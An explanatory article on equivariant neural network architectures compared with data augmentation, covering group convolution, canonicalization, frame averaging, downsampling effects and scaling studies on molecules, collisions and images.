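Augmentation makes a network ignore a change only as far as its training generalises to new inputs. An equivariant architecture doesn't depend on generalisation, because its equations produce matching outputs for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random initial ones. Some designs achieve this by changing the network's layers, while others keep an ordinary network and standardise its input.

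### Group convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products to get a response. Since the filter is the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the responses by the same amount. Rotating the image doesn't simply rotate the responses, because the filter keeps its original orientation. The network therefore has to learn four filters to find an edge in any of four orientations.

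Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, apply the same filter in every orientation as well as at every position. For example, the image might be [1 2; 3 4], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the filter [1 0; 0 −1]. The filter is as large as the image, so it has only one position. Turning the image 90 degrees clockwise gives [3 1; 4 2].

| Clockwise turn of the filter | Filter | Response to the image | Response to the turned image |
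|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | [1 0; 0 −1] | 1 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 90° | [0 1; −1 0] | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 180° | [−1 0; 0 1] | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 270° | [0 −1; 1 0] | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The list (−3, −1, 3, 1) becomes (1, −3, −1, 3) when the last number moves to the front and the others move one place to the right. The maximum of both lists is 3.

In general, the response for a transformation g, which combines a shift with a quarter turn, is

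[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where f is the image, ψ is the filter and the sum runs over the pixels y. If we transform the image by u, the response at g becomes what the response at u⁻¹g was before. The proof only renames the pixels in the sum, so it works for any numbers in the filter, and training can't break it.

Later layers have to respect the order of the list. Suppose the network first replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. The two lists become (0, 0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 3). The next filter is a list of four weights, say (1, −1, 0, 0), and the layer applies it in all four cyclic positions. The layer therefore subtracts from each number the one that follows it, and the first number from the last. The results are (0, −3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −3, 2), so the second list is still the first moved one place along. A real layer does this at every position in the image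 and adds up the results from many input maps.

Any number of these layers can be stacked, because a sequence of equivariant steps is equivariant. A tumour classifier takes the maximum over orientations and positions at the end, which makes its answer invariant. In this example, the maximum is 2 for both images.

Some common operations can break the symmetry. Cohen and Welling add the same constant to all four orientations of a filter, since separate constants would make the result depend on the image's orientation. ReLU is safe here because turning the image only moves the responses around. It isn't safe if the numbers are the coordinates of an arrow, as Lippmann and Hamprecht show in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026). Applying ReLU to the arrow (1, 1) and then giving it a half turn produces (−1, −1), but turning it first and then applying ReLU produces (0, 0).

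### Why the maximum comes last

Taking the maximum over orientations after every layer would also make the network's answer invariant, but it would lose the relative orientation of different parts of the image. Suppose an edge filter gives (5, 0, 0, 0) at two positions when the edges there are parallel, and (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) when they are at right angles. The maxima are 5 and 5 in both cases, so later layers can't use the difference.

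Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits, with 10,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. The error rate was 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network, 3.21% when the network took the maximum over rotations after every layer, and 2.28% when it did so only at the end.

The last of these networks had about as many weights as the ordinary one but needed more computation. An ordinary layer with 20 input maps and 20 output maps stores 400 small grids of weights. The equivariant layer has 10 filters, each with one grid for each of the 10 × 4 input maps, so it also stores 400 grids. But it applies each grid in four orientations, which takes about four times as much computation. The overhead that Cohen and Welling call negligible is only the computation needed to rotate the filters.

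The same principle works in newer kinds of network, such as Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. Turning the image changes the order in which an ordinary Mamba reads the patches. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used four reading paths that are quarter turns of one another and adapted the other layers to match. They proved that the resulting network is exactly equivariant to quarter turns. It matched or beat ordinary versions on most of their benchmarks with 40% to 70% fewer weights.

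Group convolution has to list every transformation, so it can't include rotations by every possible angle. Molecules can have any orientation, and when one rotates, its energy should stay the same while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. One solution is to restrict the network to operations whose results rotate with the input vectors, such as adding two vectors or multiplying one by a number computed from lengths and angles. These designs are exact for all rotations, but the operations they need for more complex features can be slow.

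### Standard poses and frames

A simpler approach, called *canonicalization*, is to turn every input to a standard pose before it enters an ordinary network. For the small image above, the rule could be to turn it until the largest number is at the top left. Both [1 2; 3 4] and [3 1; 4 2] then become [4 3; 2 1], so the network must give both the same answer. If the output should turn with the image, the program turns the network's output back.

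This needs only one run of the network and works with any architecture, but it is unstable when two pixels nearly tie for the largest value. The image [5.01 1; 2 5] already has its largest value at the top left. If the two large values change places, the image becomes [5 1; 2 5.01], and the rule rotates it by 180 degrees to [5.01 2; 1 5]. Changing two pixels by 0.01 has changed the other two by 1 in the network's input. Even a network that responds smoothly to its input can therefore give a very different answer after a tiny change to the image.

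Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule avoids such jumps for rotations of a cloud with at least as many points as dimensions. The same is true of reordering the points in two or more dimensions. Learning the rule from data can't help, since the theorem covers every possible rule.

A simpler case from the same paper shows why. Suppose that numbers count as the same if they differ by a whole number, like positions on a circular track. A standard form y(x) must then differ from x by a whole number. If y never jumps, that whole number can't change as x moves from 0 to 1, so y(1) = y(0) + 1. But 0 and 1 count as the same number and must have the same standard form, so y must jump somewhere. Some other cases have a rule without jumps, such as sorting a list of numbers or moving a cloud of points so that its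 first point is at the origin.

*Frame averaging* uses a few poses instead of one. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, give an example for clouds of points, such as the atoms of a molecule. A program moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and finds its principal axes, starting with the direction in which the points vary most. An axis doesn't have a front end and a back end, so three axes can point in 2³ = 8 ways, or four if the developer wants only rotations and no reflections. The program puts the molecule in each of these poses and averages the network's outputs:

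f_F(X) = (1/|F(X)|) Σ f(g⁻¹X).

Here F(X) is the *frame*, the set of transformations g that the program chooses for the input X. The result is exactly invariant if F(gX) = gF(X). Turning the molecule then turns the set of poses with it, so the network receives the same standardised copies. A frame with one element is a canonicalization, and one that contains the whole group gives orbit averaging. Puny and colleagues also prove that a network averaged over a frame can still approximate any invariant function that the original network could.

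The method has problems with inputs that are themselves symmetric. The corners of a square vary equally in every direction, so their principal axes are undefined. If the shape is almost square, a small movement of one corner can make the axes change direction abruptly. Dym and colleagues prove that no finite frame avoids such jumps for all rotations in the plane. For reorderings of n points in two or more dimensions, a frame must include all n! orderings to avoid them.

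They fix this by giving each pose a weight that falls to zero before the pose drops out of the frame. For ten distinct points in three dimensions, such a weighted frame needs at most 27 orderings, compared with 3,628,800 for the full average. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses canonicalization to guide the design of better frames.

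All these methods leave the network's inner layers unconstrained. Zhao and colleagues see this as a drawback of averaging over all the rotated copies of an image, because the network processes each copy separately and can't combine information from different orientations until the end. In their experiments, averaging was not competitive with building equivariance into every layer.

### What a correct symmetry is worth

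An invariant model doesn't have to learn from examples that a change is irrelevant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate how much this helps a linear model, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. They compare the least-squares fit with its orbit average. If there are n training examples and n > d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by

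σ² dim A / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs, and dim A is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out.

For the 2 × 2 image, d = 4. A linear model that is invariant to quarter turns must give all four pixels the same weight, so it has one free weight instead of four, and dim A = 3. With 25 examples and a noise variance of 1, the gain is 3/20, or 0.15. The ordinary fit has an expected error of 4/20, or 0.20, beyond the unavoidable noise, so the symmetry removes three quarters of that error. With 205 examples, the gain is only 0.015.

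A larger group doesn't necessarily give a larger gain. A linear model that is invariant to all 24 rearrangements of four pixels has one free weight, as does a model that is invariant to only the four quarter turns, so both have the same gain. A model that is invariant to swapping the left and right columns has two free weights, so its gain is 0.10.

The formula assumes that the correct function is linear and invariant, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, that the noise is independent of the inputs, and that the transformations preserve lengths. With fewer than d − 1 examples, there is a gain even without noise, because the data alone don't determine all the weights.

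Elesedy and Zaidi give a more general result that holds for any predictor, including a neural network. If the correct function is invariant and transformed inputs are as common as the originals, orbit averaging reduces the expected squared error by exactly the average variance of the predictor's outputs within an orbit. For the first tissue image in the earlier example, this variance is 0.02. If a network has already learned the symmetry from its data, the variance is zero and averaging does not reduce its error.

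This result compares a predictor with its own orbit average. It doesn't guarantee that a group-convolutional network will do better than an ordinary one, since the two may learn quite different functions. If the symmetry is wrong, the errors it forces on the model can also outweigh the gain.

### Which changes an architecture can ignore

A developer can build in an invariance only if a rule computes the changed input from the original and the changes form a group. Shifts, quarter turns and reflections of an image meet both conditions, as does reordering a set of items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe networks that add up messages from neighbouring atoms, so the numbering of the atoms doesn't matter. The networks also use only the differences between positions, so the molecule's location doesn't matter.

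The rule "the author's tone should not matter" doesn't meet these conditions. As with genre, no formula can turn an angry review into a calm one, and a rewrite can't be reliably undone. The developer could try a kind of canonicalization, in which a language model rewrites every review in a neutral tone before classification. This might help, but it would guarantee invariance only if the angry and calm versions became exactly the same text.

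Many changes to photographs have a similar problem. Moving the camera around a car reveals a side that isn't in the original picture, so no program can compute the new view from that picture alone.

A developer can build in invariance to swapping two particular words, such as "horror" and "romantic", because a second swap restores the text. The simplest design gives both words the same internal representation, so swapping them never changes the network's output. This guarantee holds for every review, including reviews unlike any in the training data, but it doesn't extend to other genre words.

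### How downsampling breaks the guarantee

Convolutional networks usually shrink their grids of responses as they go, for example by keeping only every second number. This saves computation but can destroy the surrounding layers' equivariance. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give an example with a filter that responds at only one position. In the simplified version below, the second signal is the first shifted by one place, and blurring doubles each number and adds its two neighbours.

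| Step | First signal | Second signal | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Every second number of the blurred signal | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Only values above 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 and 2 |

Without the blur, keeping every second number of the original signals would remove the response from the first signal but not from the second, an effect called aliasing. Blurring spreads the response over several positions, so both signals have the same sum after downsampling. But a network also contains operations such as ReLU, and in this example a threshold makes the sums differ again. Blurring therefore reduces the problem but does not guarantee invariance.

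The effect is large in real networks. Azulay and Weiss tested six of them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, shifting or resizing each by a single pixel. In some tests, this changed the network's top prediction for almost 30% of the photographs. The worst results came from small pictures on a larger background, which were unlike the training images. In one such test, the predictions of networks that blurred before downsampling still changed about 15% of the time. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, a network without any downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as one with it. For larger images, leaving out downsampling would take too much computation.

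The networks they tested are old, but the problem also affects group convolution. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) shows that a single row of pixels can determine whether a network is equivariant to quarter turns. If a layer places 2 × 2 windows on a 5 × 5 image, moving two pixels at a time from the top left corner, the windows miss the last row and column. After a quarter turn, they miss a different edge of the original image, so the layer uses different pixels.

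The windows cover the same pixels in every orientation if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the layer's input, k is the width of the window and s is the step. A window of width 3 and a step of 2 work for a width of 33, because 30 is divisible by 2, but not for 32. To test this, the team trained a small group-convolutional network to tell an image from its own quarter turn, which should be impossible for an invariant network. It succeeded perfectly with an image 32 pixels wide and failed with one 33 pixels wide.

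Choosing a suitable image size therefore restores the guarantee for quarter turns, as long as every layer meets the condition. Other repairs change the downsampling. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces layers that shrink the grid and remain exactly equivariant to shifts and other groups. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) extends blurring to networks that reduce the number of orientations they represent, and reports better equivariance and accuracy on rotated digits and CIFAR-10.

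Rotations by other angles remain harder. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) explains that aliasing in many common network operations breaks equivariance to continuous rotations and to shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

### Letting the data override the symmetry

Exact equivariance is too strict for a digit classifier that should ignore small tilts but not half turns. *Relaxed equivariance* makes the symmetry a preference that enough evidence can override. For example, a developer can add an unconstrained part to each equivariant layer and penalise large weights in that part.

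Suppose that a mirror reflection swaps two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently with a variance of 1. The correct output is 3x₁ + x₂, which equals 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂). An invariant linear model can use only the sum of the pixels. A relaxed model can also use b(x₁ − x₂), at the cost of a penalty λb². Minimising the expected total squared error over n examples plus this penalty gives

b = 2n / (2n + λ).

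With λ = 20, b rises from 0.5 with 10 examples to 0.99 with 1,000, approaching the correct value of 1. The 2026 paper *How far can symmetry help?* found a similar dependence on the amount of data, but it compared imposing a symmetry fully with not imposing it at all.

The networks that break equivariance through downsampling show what such freedom can do in practice, although nobody designed them for it. Edixhoven and colleagues compared them with exactly equivariant networks by changing the image size. They tested each network on images in their usual orientation and on copies in all four orientations. The accuracies, in percent, were:

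| Images and test | Ordinary | Approximately equivariant | Exactly equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual orientation | 93.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, all four orientations | 52.7 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet, usual orientation | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet, all four orientations | 48.1 | 60.0 | 72.6 |
| Tissue, usual orientation | 85.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Tissue, all four orientations | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

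On CIFAR-10, a network free to break the symmetry gained 1.4 points on upright photographs but lost 14 points across all four orientations. On ImageNet, this freedom brought no gain even on upright photographs. Both kinds of equivariant network beat the ordinary one on upright photographs, where the symmetry should matter least, so part of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

Edixhoven and colleagues cite some earlier designs that became more accurate by deliberately relaxing the symmetry. The 2025 paper *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* instead starts with an unconstrained network that becomes equivariant during training. In both cases, the network's equivariance depends on the training data, so it is no longer guaranteed for unfamiliar inputs.

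The orientation of the tissue images is arbitrary, yet the last layers of the approximately equivariant network became less equivariant during training. Edixhoven and colleagues ask whether relaxed networks perform better or only exploit unknown biases in the data. If a laboratory happened to mount cancerous samples in one direction more often, a relaxed network could learn to use that direction as a cue, which would raise its score on test images from the same laboratory.

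## Augmentation and equivariant architectures compared

A chemist who wants a network to ignore a molecule's orientation can use either an equivariant architecture or data augmentation. The choice depends on which gives lower error for the same amount of data and computing power, and on whether that changes as data and computing power increase.

Supporters of ordinary networks argue that a symmetry is only one of many regularities in the data, so a large network will learn it anyway. Ordinary networks are also simpler to write and usually make better use of GPUs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, link the case for ordinary networks to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", the idea that general systems trained at a larger scale tend to overtake systems with built-in human knowledge.

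Ngo and Ravanbakhsh themselves take the opposite view, that a built-in symmetry makes the task easier and matters more at larger scales. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, suggest why the benefit might last. Training gradually rules out functions that don't fit the data. An ordinary network starts with almost every possible function, while an equivariant network starts with only those that respect the symmetry, so it may need fewer training steps even when data are unlimited.

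The two views predict different curves. In many experiments, a network's test loss L falls with the amount of training computation C as L = F C^(−γ), where F and γ are constants that researchers fit to the results. The ratio of the two losses is then

L_equivariant / L_ordinary = (F_equivariant / F_ordinary) × C^(γ_ordinary − γ_equivariant).

If the ordinary network has the larger exponent γ, it eventually catches up. If the exponents are equal, the equivariant network keeps the same relative advantage at every scale, and if its exponent is larger, the advantage grows.

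### AlphaFold 3 and the models after it

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, had an equivariant architecture. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, relied on data augmentation instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit, as did a group working on conformers, the shapes a molecule can take. Both groups' decisions to forgo equivariance attracted a lot of attention because these are geometric problems, where built-in symmetry should help most.

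AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that a leading structure model doesn't need built-in equivariance. It is weaker evidence that equivariance is useless at scale, because AlphaFold 2 and 3 differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of equivariance.

Later models differ in their approach. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, list TransIP, Zatom-1 and TABASCO among the models that followed AlphaFold 3 in using augmentation. They also describe an intermediate approach in the atomic simulation model Orb-v3, which encourages equivariance with an extra loss term. UMA, a 2025 family of models for molecules and materials, kept an equivariant network called eSEN.

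### A constant advantage on colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network predicts the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, should rotate the prediction in the same way. The team compared an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with an equivariant transformer of similar design, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

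At every budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. Their 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the results are consistent with a constant advantage. Extrapolating the central estimates would have the advantage shrink slowly and disappear near 10²⁷ operations, but that is much too far beyond the experiments to be a useful prediction.

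To halve its loss, the ordinary transformer would need 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much computation. That is a large saving in computation, but much of it may not shorten training until someone writes faster code. The equivariant transformer's code used the GPUs less efficiently, and two models with the same number of operations could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten.

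In a second set of runs, the team fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. With less data, the networks saw each scene more often, and the ordinary transformer fell further behind the equivariant one. But when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of epochs on randomly transformed copies of the scenes, it used a small dataset as efficiently as the equivariant transformer did. This augmentation made no difference when the network saw each scene only once, presumably because every scene was already new to it.

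In this experiment, the common advice to build in a symmetry when data are scarce held only when the alternative was an ordinary network that was trained without augmentation or couldn't be trained for long enough.

### A growing advantage on molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They used 34 million molecules, and in the main experiments they trained each network on each molecule once. All four kinds pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they handle the atoms' positions differently.

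| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent γ | Cut in loss from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

The last column follows from the exponent, since 10^(−0.142) is 0.72 and 10^(−0.403) is 0.40. A higher-order feature contains more directional detail than an arrow, such as how widely the surrounding atoms spread along different axes. If these power laws continue to hold, a thousandfold increase in computation reduces the ratio of eSEN's loss to the unconstrained network's by a factor of about 6.

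The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU hours, so slow equivariant code doesn't reverse it. The gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network also remained large on a smaller but more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

### What else differs between the networks

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations by construction, but their exponents differ widely. The exponent rises by 0.031 from the unconstrained network to EGNN, and by another 0.230 from EGNN to eSEN. It also rose within eSEN when the highest order of the features increased from 2 to 4, though the network was equivariant at both settings. Most of the improvement therefore came from richer geometric features rather than from equivariance itself.

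Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could reply that equivariance makes these features usable, because it determines how they must change when the molecule rotates. One test would be to give an unconstrained network the same higher-order features as inputs, but the study does not include this control.

The networks also differed in size and depth. The unconstrained ones had 5 layers and up to 79 million weights, while the eSEN ones had 12 layers and at most 3.7 million weights. GemNet-OC collected information from atoms up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for three of the architectures but took eSEN's settings from earlier work. They had good reasons for the different depths, since the unconstrained network got worse with more layers, but the exponents still come from networks of different sizes and shapes. These experiments don't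 show whether eSEN would keep its exponent at 79 million weights.

The ranking of these four designs is probably real, because the differences are large and two ways of fitting the curves gave similar exponents. It is less certain how much of the ranking is explained by symmetry.

### Putting the symmetry in the loss

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network symmetry through its training loss. For each molecule, they made five randomly rotated copies, rotated the correct forces to match, and added the average error on these copies to the ordinary loss. Despite its name, this "symmetry loss" is a form of augmentation rather than a consistency loss, because it compares each output with the correct answer.

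The exponent for computation did not change. The network learned slightly more from each molecule, but each training step now processed six versions of the molecule instead of one. With an exponent of about 0.14, spreading the same computation over six times as many versions raises the loss by a factor of 6^0.14, or about 1.3, unless the network learns something new from the extra versions. The measured curve moved by roughly this amount, so the extra versions were mostly wasted computation when fresh molecules were available. These results cover only one symmetry loss, and another would not train stably.

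Augmentation was much more useful when data were limited. Trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 epochs, the unconstrained network eventually began to overfit, and its loss stopped following the power law. Random rotations restored the exponent of about 0.14. They worked about as well as fresh data, but even with fresh data the network's exponent had never matched eSEN's. The gap to eSEN kept growing during the 100 epochs.

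Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies of the input at test time barely helped, and the benefit levelled off by about 32 rotations, so differences between those predictions can't have caused much of its error. The network had apparently learned most of the symmetry but still improved more slowly than eSEN. This suggests that eSEN's advantage comes mainly from how it represents a molecule, and that learning a symmetry doesn't provide every benefit of a well-designed equivariant network.

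### Why the two studies disagree on exponents

The equivariant transformer in the collision study uses features that describe points, directions and rotations. These are closer to EGNN's arrows than to eSEN's higher-order features. EGNN's exponent was only 0.031 above that of the unconstrained network. The collision study's intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a difference of that size, but not one as large as eSEN's. The results may therefore conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest.

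Both studies also fitted the loss as a sum of two terms,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. If a developer divides a fixed budget between N and D as well as possible, the exponent for computation is γ = αβ/(α + β).

| Study and network | α (weights) | β (data) | γ (computation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, ordinary | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
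| Collisions, equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.146 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.392 |

In both studies, equivariance increased the benefit of more data. In the collision study, it also reduced the benefit of more weights, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant transformer can represent free fall with very few weights but needs many more to model collisions precisely. This could explain why adding weights reduced its loss slowly, in which case the slow improvement would be specific to the task rather than a general effect of symmetry.

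Their fit also suggests that the best way to use more computation depends on the architecture. With ten times the computation, the ordinary transformer should be about twice as large and train on 5 times as much data, while the equivariant one should be almost 5 times as large and train on twice as much data. For molecules, model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion with every architecture.

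The comparison also depends on the baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried an ordinary transformer that received the atoms' coordinates directly, but its loss soon stopped falling, so they used message-passing networks instead. Their study therefore has no scaling curve for the kind of network that supporters of augmentation most often recommend. The collision study has one, but its largest training run used about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of 2024.

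### Generating molecules

Predicting an energy takes one pass through a network, while generating a molecule takes many, so small inconsistencies can accumulate. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* with VoxMol, a convolutional network that represents molecules on a three-dimensional grid. VoxMol generates related molecules by starting from a known one and repeatedly adding and removing noise. Rotating the starting molecule shouldn't change the kinds of molecules it generates.

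With augmentation, VoxMol quickly learned to remove noise consistently at every orientation, even when trained on only 1% of the 1.1 million training molecules. Generating molecules was harder. The table gives the percentage of generated molecules that were chemically stable. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results with and without rotation for polar surface area, a chemical property. A value of 0 means no difference.

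| Network and training | Stable, not rotated | Stable, rotated | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry, 0.5 million weights | 41% | 41% | 0.001 |
| VoxMol, 111 million weights | 72% | 71% | 0.003 |
| VoxMol, 28 million weights | 67% | 64% | 0.029 |
| VoxMol, half the data | 75% | 70% | 0.050 |
| VoxMol, no augmentation | 66% | 61% | 0.022 |

Only the largest VoxMol trained on all the data came close to the equivariant network's consistency. The differences in stability are small compared with the variation between starting molecules, but the same pattern is clearer in the divergences, which rose at least sevenfold with less data or fewer weights.

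The equivariant network had about 200 times fewer weights, so this isn't a fair test of the quality each approach can reach. It does illustrate how slowly the equivariant network trains for its size, since one epoch took 90 minutes for this small network and two hours for the full VoxMol. For a similar training time, VoxMol produced many more stable molecules, though only 57% of its molecules were unique, compared with 95% for the equivariant network.

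Nowara and colleagues also found that VoxMol's internal representation of a molecule changed considerably when the molecule was rotated, even though its reconstructions stayed nearly the same. They suspect that the model learns the same information redundantly for different orientations, which would explain why it needs so many weights.

### Rotated photographs

Zhao and colleagues compared augmentation with built-in symmetry on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using an ordinary vision Mamba and their equivariant version. They trained both with four ranges of random rotation, then tested them on upright photographs and on quarter turns. The accuracies, in percent, were:

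| Rotations in training | Ordinary, upright | Ordinary, worst quarter turn | Equivariant, upright and all quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 74.9 | 88.5 |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.8 | 75.7 | 88.6 |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Up to 180° either way | 86.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Training on every angle removed most of the ordinary network's weakness but lowered its score on upright photographs by 1.5 points. The equivariant network had a third as many weights and did not have this trade-off. It needed about the same number of operations but ran 1.2 times slower. The test favours the equivariant network, since quarter turns are exactly the rotations its equations cover.

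The benefit was larger for images without a natural upright position. In labelling every pixel, the larger equivariant network scored 3 to 6 points higher than the ordinary one on two sets of aerial or satellite images and 3 to 5 points higher on two sets of medical images. On everyday photographs and street scenes, it scored between 1.8 points lower and 1.3 points higher. Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the typical layout of the labels changed when they rotated the images. This measure was at most 0.05 for the aerial and medical images and between 0.10 and 0.86 for the others. A developer can calculate it from the training labels before choosing an architecture, but eight datasets are too few to show that it reliably predicts the benefit.

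### When averaging gives the same result

*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate*, the preprint with the wrong-group control, also has a case where the two methods become identical. The task is to classify points in a plane, where a point at angle θ is positive if cos(nθ) > 0. The positive regions form n petals, so a turn by 360/n degrees leaves every label unchanged. The equivariant model is a small network with orbit averaging over these n turns.

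Theory predicts that a group of n transformations reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of n. This is an exchange rate of 1 on the paper's scale, meaning that each doubling of n halves the data needed relative to an unconstrained network. The measured rate was 1.28, but the experiment is too noisy to confirm the prediction. The more cautious interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps in the amount of data gave −0.82 with an even wider interval. With 12 petals, the equivariant model needed 400 examples to reach the target of 80% accuracy in the main experiment and 1,600 in a replication.

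The augmented network was trained on all n copies but tested on only one. With three petals, it needed 3,200 examples in the replication, compared with 50 for the equivariant model. With four or more, it never reached 80%, even with 6,400 examples. Averaging its outputs over all n copies at test time made it match the equivariant model exactly, in every epoch of every matched run.

The two models match with averaging at test time because the program also averaged the augmented network's outputs during training, before comparing them with the label. They therefore perform the same computation. Ordinary augmentation compares each copy's output with the label separately. Suppose the outputs for four copies of a positive point are 9, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is 1.5, which is correct, although three of the four outputs are wrong. Training on the mean does little to make the network classify each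 copy correctly, so its failure without averaging is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation.

The author claims the exact match only for models that average just their final output, not for networks with equivariant inner layers. For the photographs, Zhao and colleagues built an ordinary Mamba that averaged its outputs over four rotations. They had to halve its width to keep the number of operations the same, and it reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the network with equivariant layers.

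### Symmetries that transformers learn easily

Some symmetries may be easier for a transformer to learn than others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes given as point clouds. They varied the kind of transformation and the number of transformed copies per shape, then measured accuracy and how much the predicted probabilities changed under new transformations.

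The transformer needed few copies to learn to ignore shifts or changes of size, and somewhat more for rotations and reflections. Combinations, such as a rotation together with a shift, were harder. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, were hardest. Accuracy stayed lower for these even with many copies, although the labels in one of the two datasets didn't depend on such transformations.

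The way a transformer compares points helps explain this. For each pair of points xᵢ and xⱼ, it computes a score proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' dot product, which rotations preserve. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is still 1. Stretching the original points horizontally by a factor of 2 gives (2, 0) and (2, 1), whose dot product is 4.

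The matrix doesn't need to have exactly this form, because the next step depends only on the differences between the scores for a given point. In a transformer trained with 16 rotations of each shape, the resulting attention weights hardly changed when the team rotated new shapes. This is some evidence that the network learned a general rule, at least in this part of its computation, instead of memorising each orientation.

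The team also trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformer stayed largely invariant to changes of size but struggled more with large shifts. Developers can often avoid the problem with shifts by centring the input, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did with their molecules, which leaves only the rotations to learn. The transformer had just two layers, so these experiments are better evidence about which symmetries suit this architecture than about how many copies a large model would need.

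### Choosing a method

An equivariant architecture is the better choice when the symmetry is exact, the inputs have no preferred orientation, and efficient layers already exist for the task. Aerial images, tissue samples and forces between atoms meet these conditions. The advantage is greater if the architecture also provides useful features, as eSEN does, because a network that has learned the symmetry from augmentation may still lack them.

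Augmentation is a good choice when developers want to use a standard architecture, or when the symmetry holds only over a limited range. It works best when there are few distinct examples but enough computation for many passes over them. If each example will be used only once, transformed copies add little, and the computation is better used on new data. The network also needs enough capacity to handle every orientation, especially when it generates its output over many steps.

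Averaging outputs at test time is useful for an already trained network if its answers still vary with orientation and there is enough time and compute for the extra passes.

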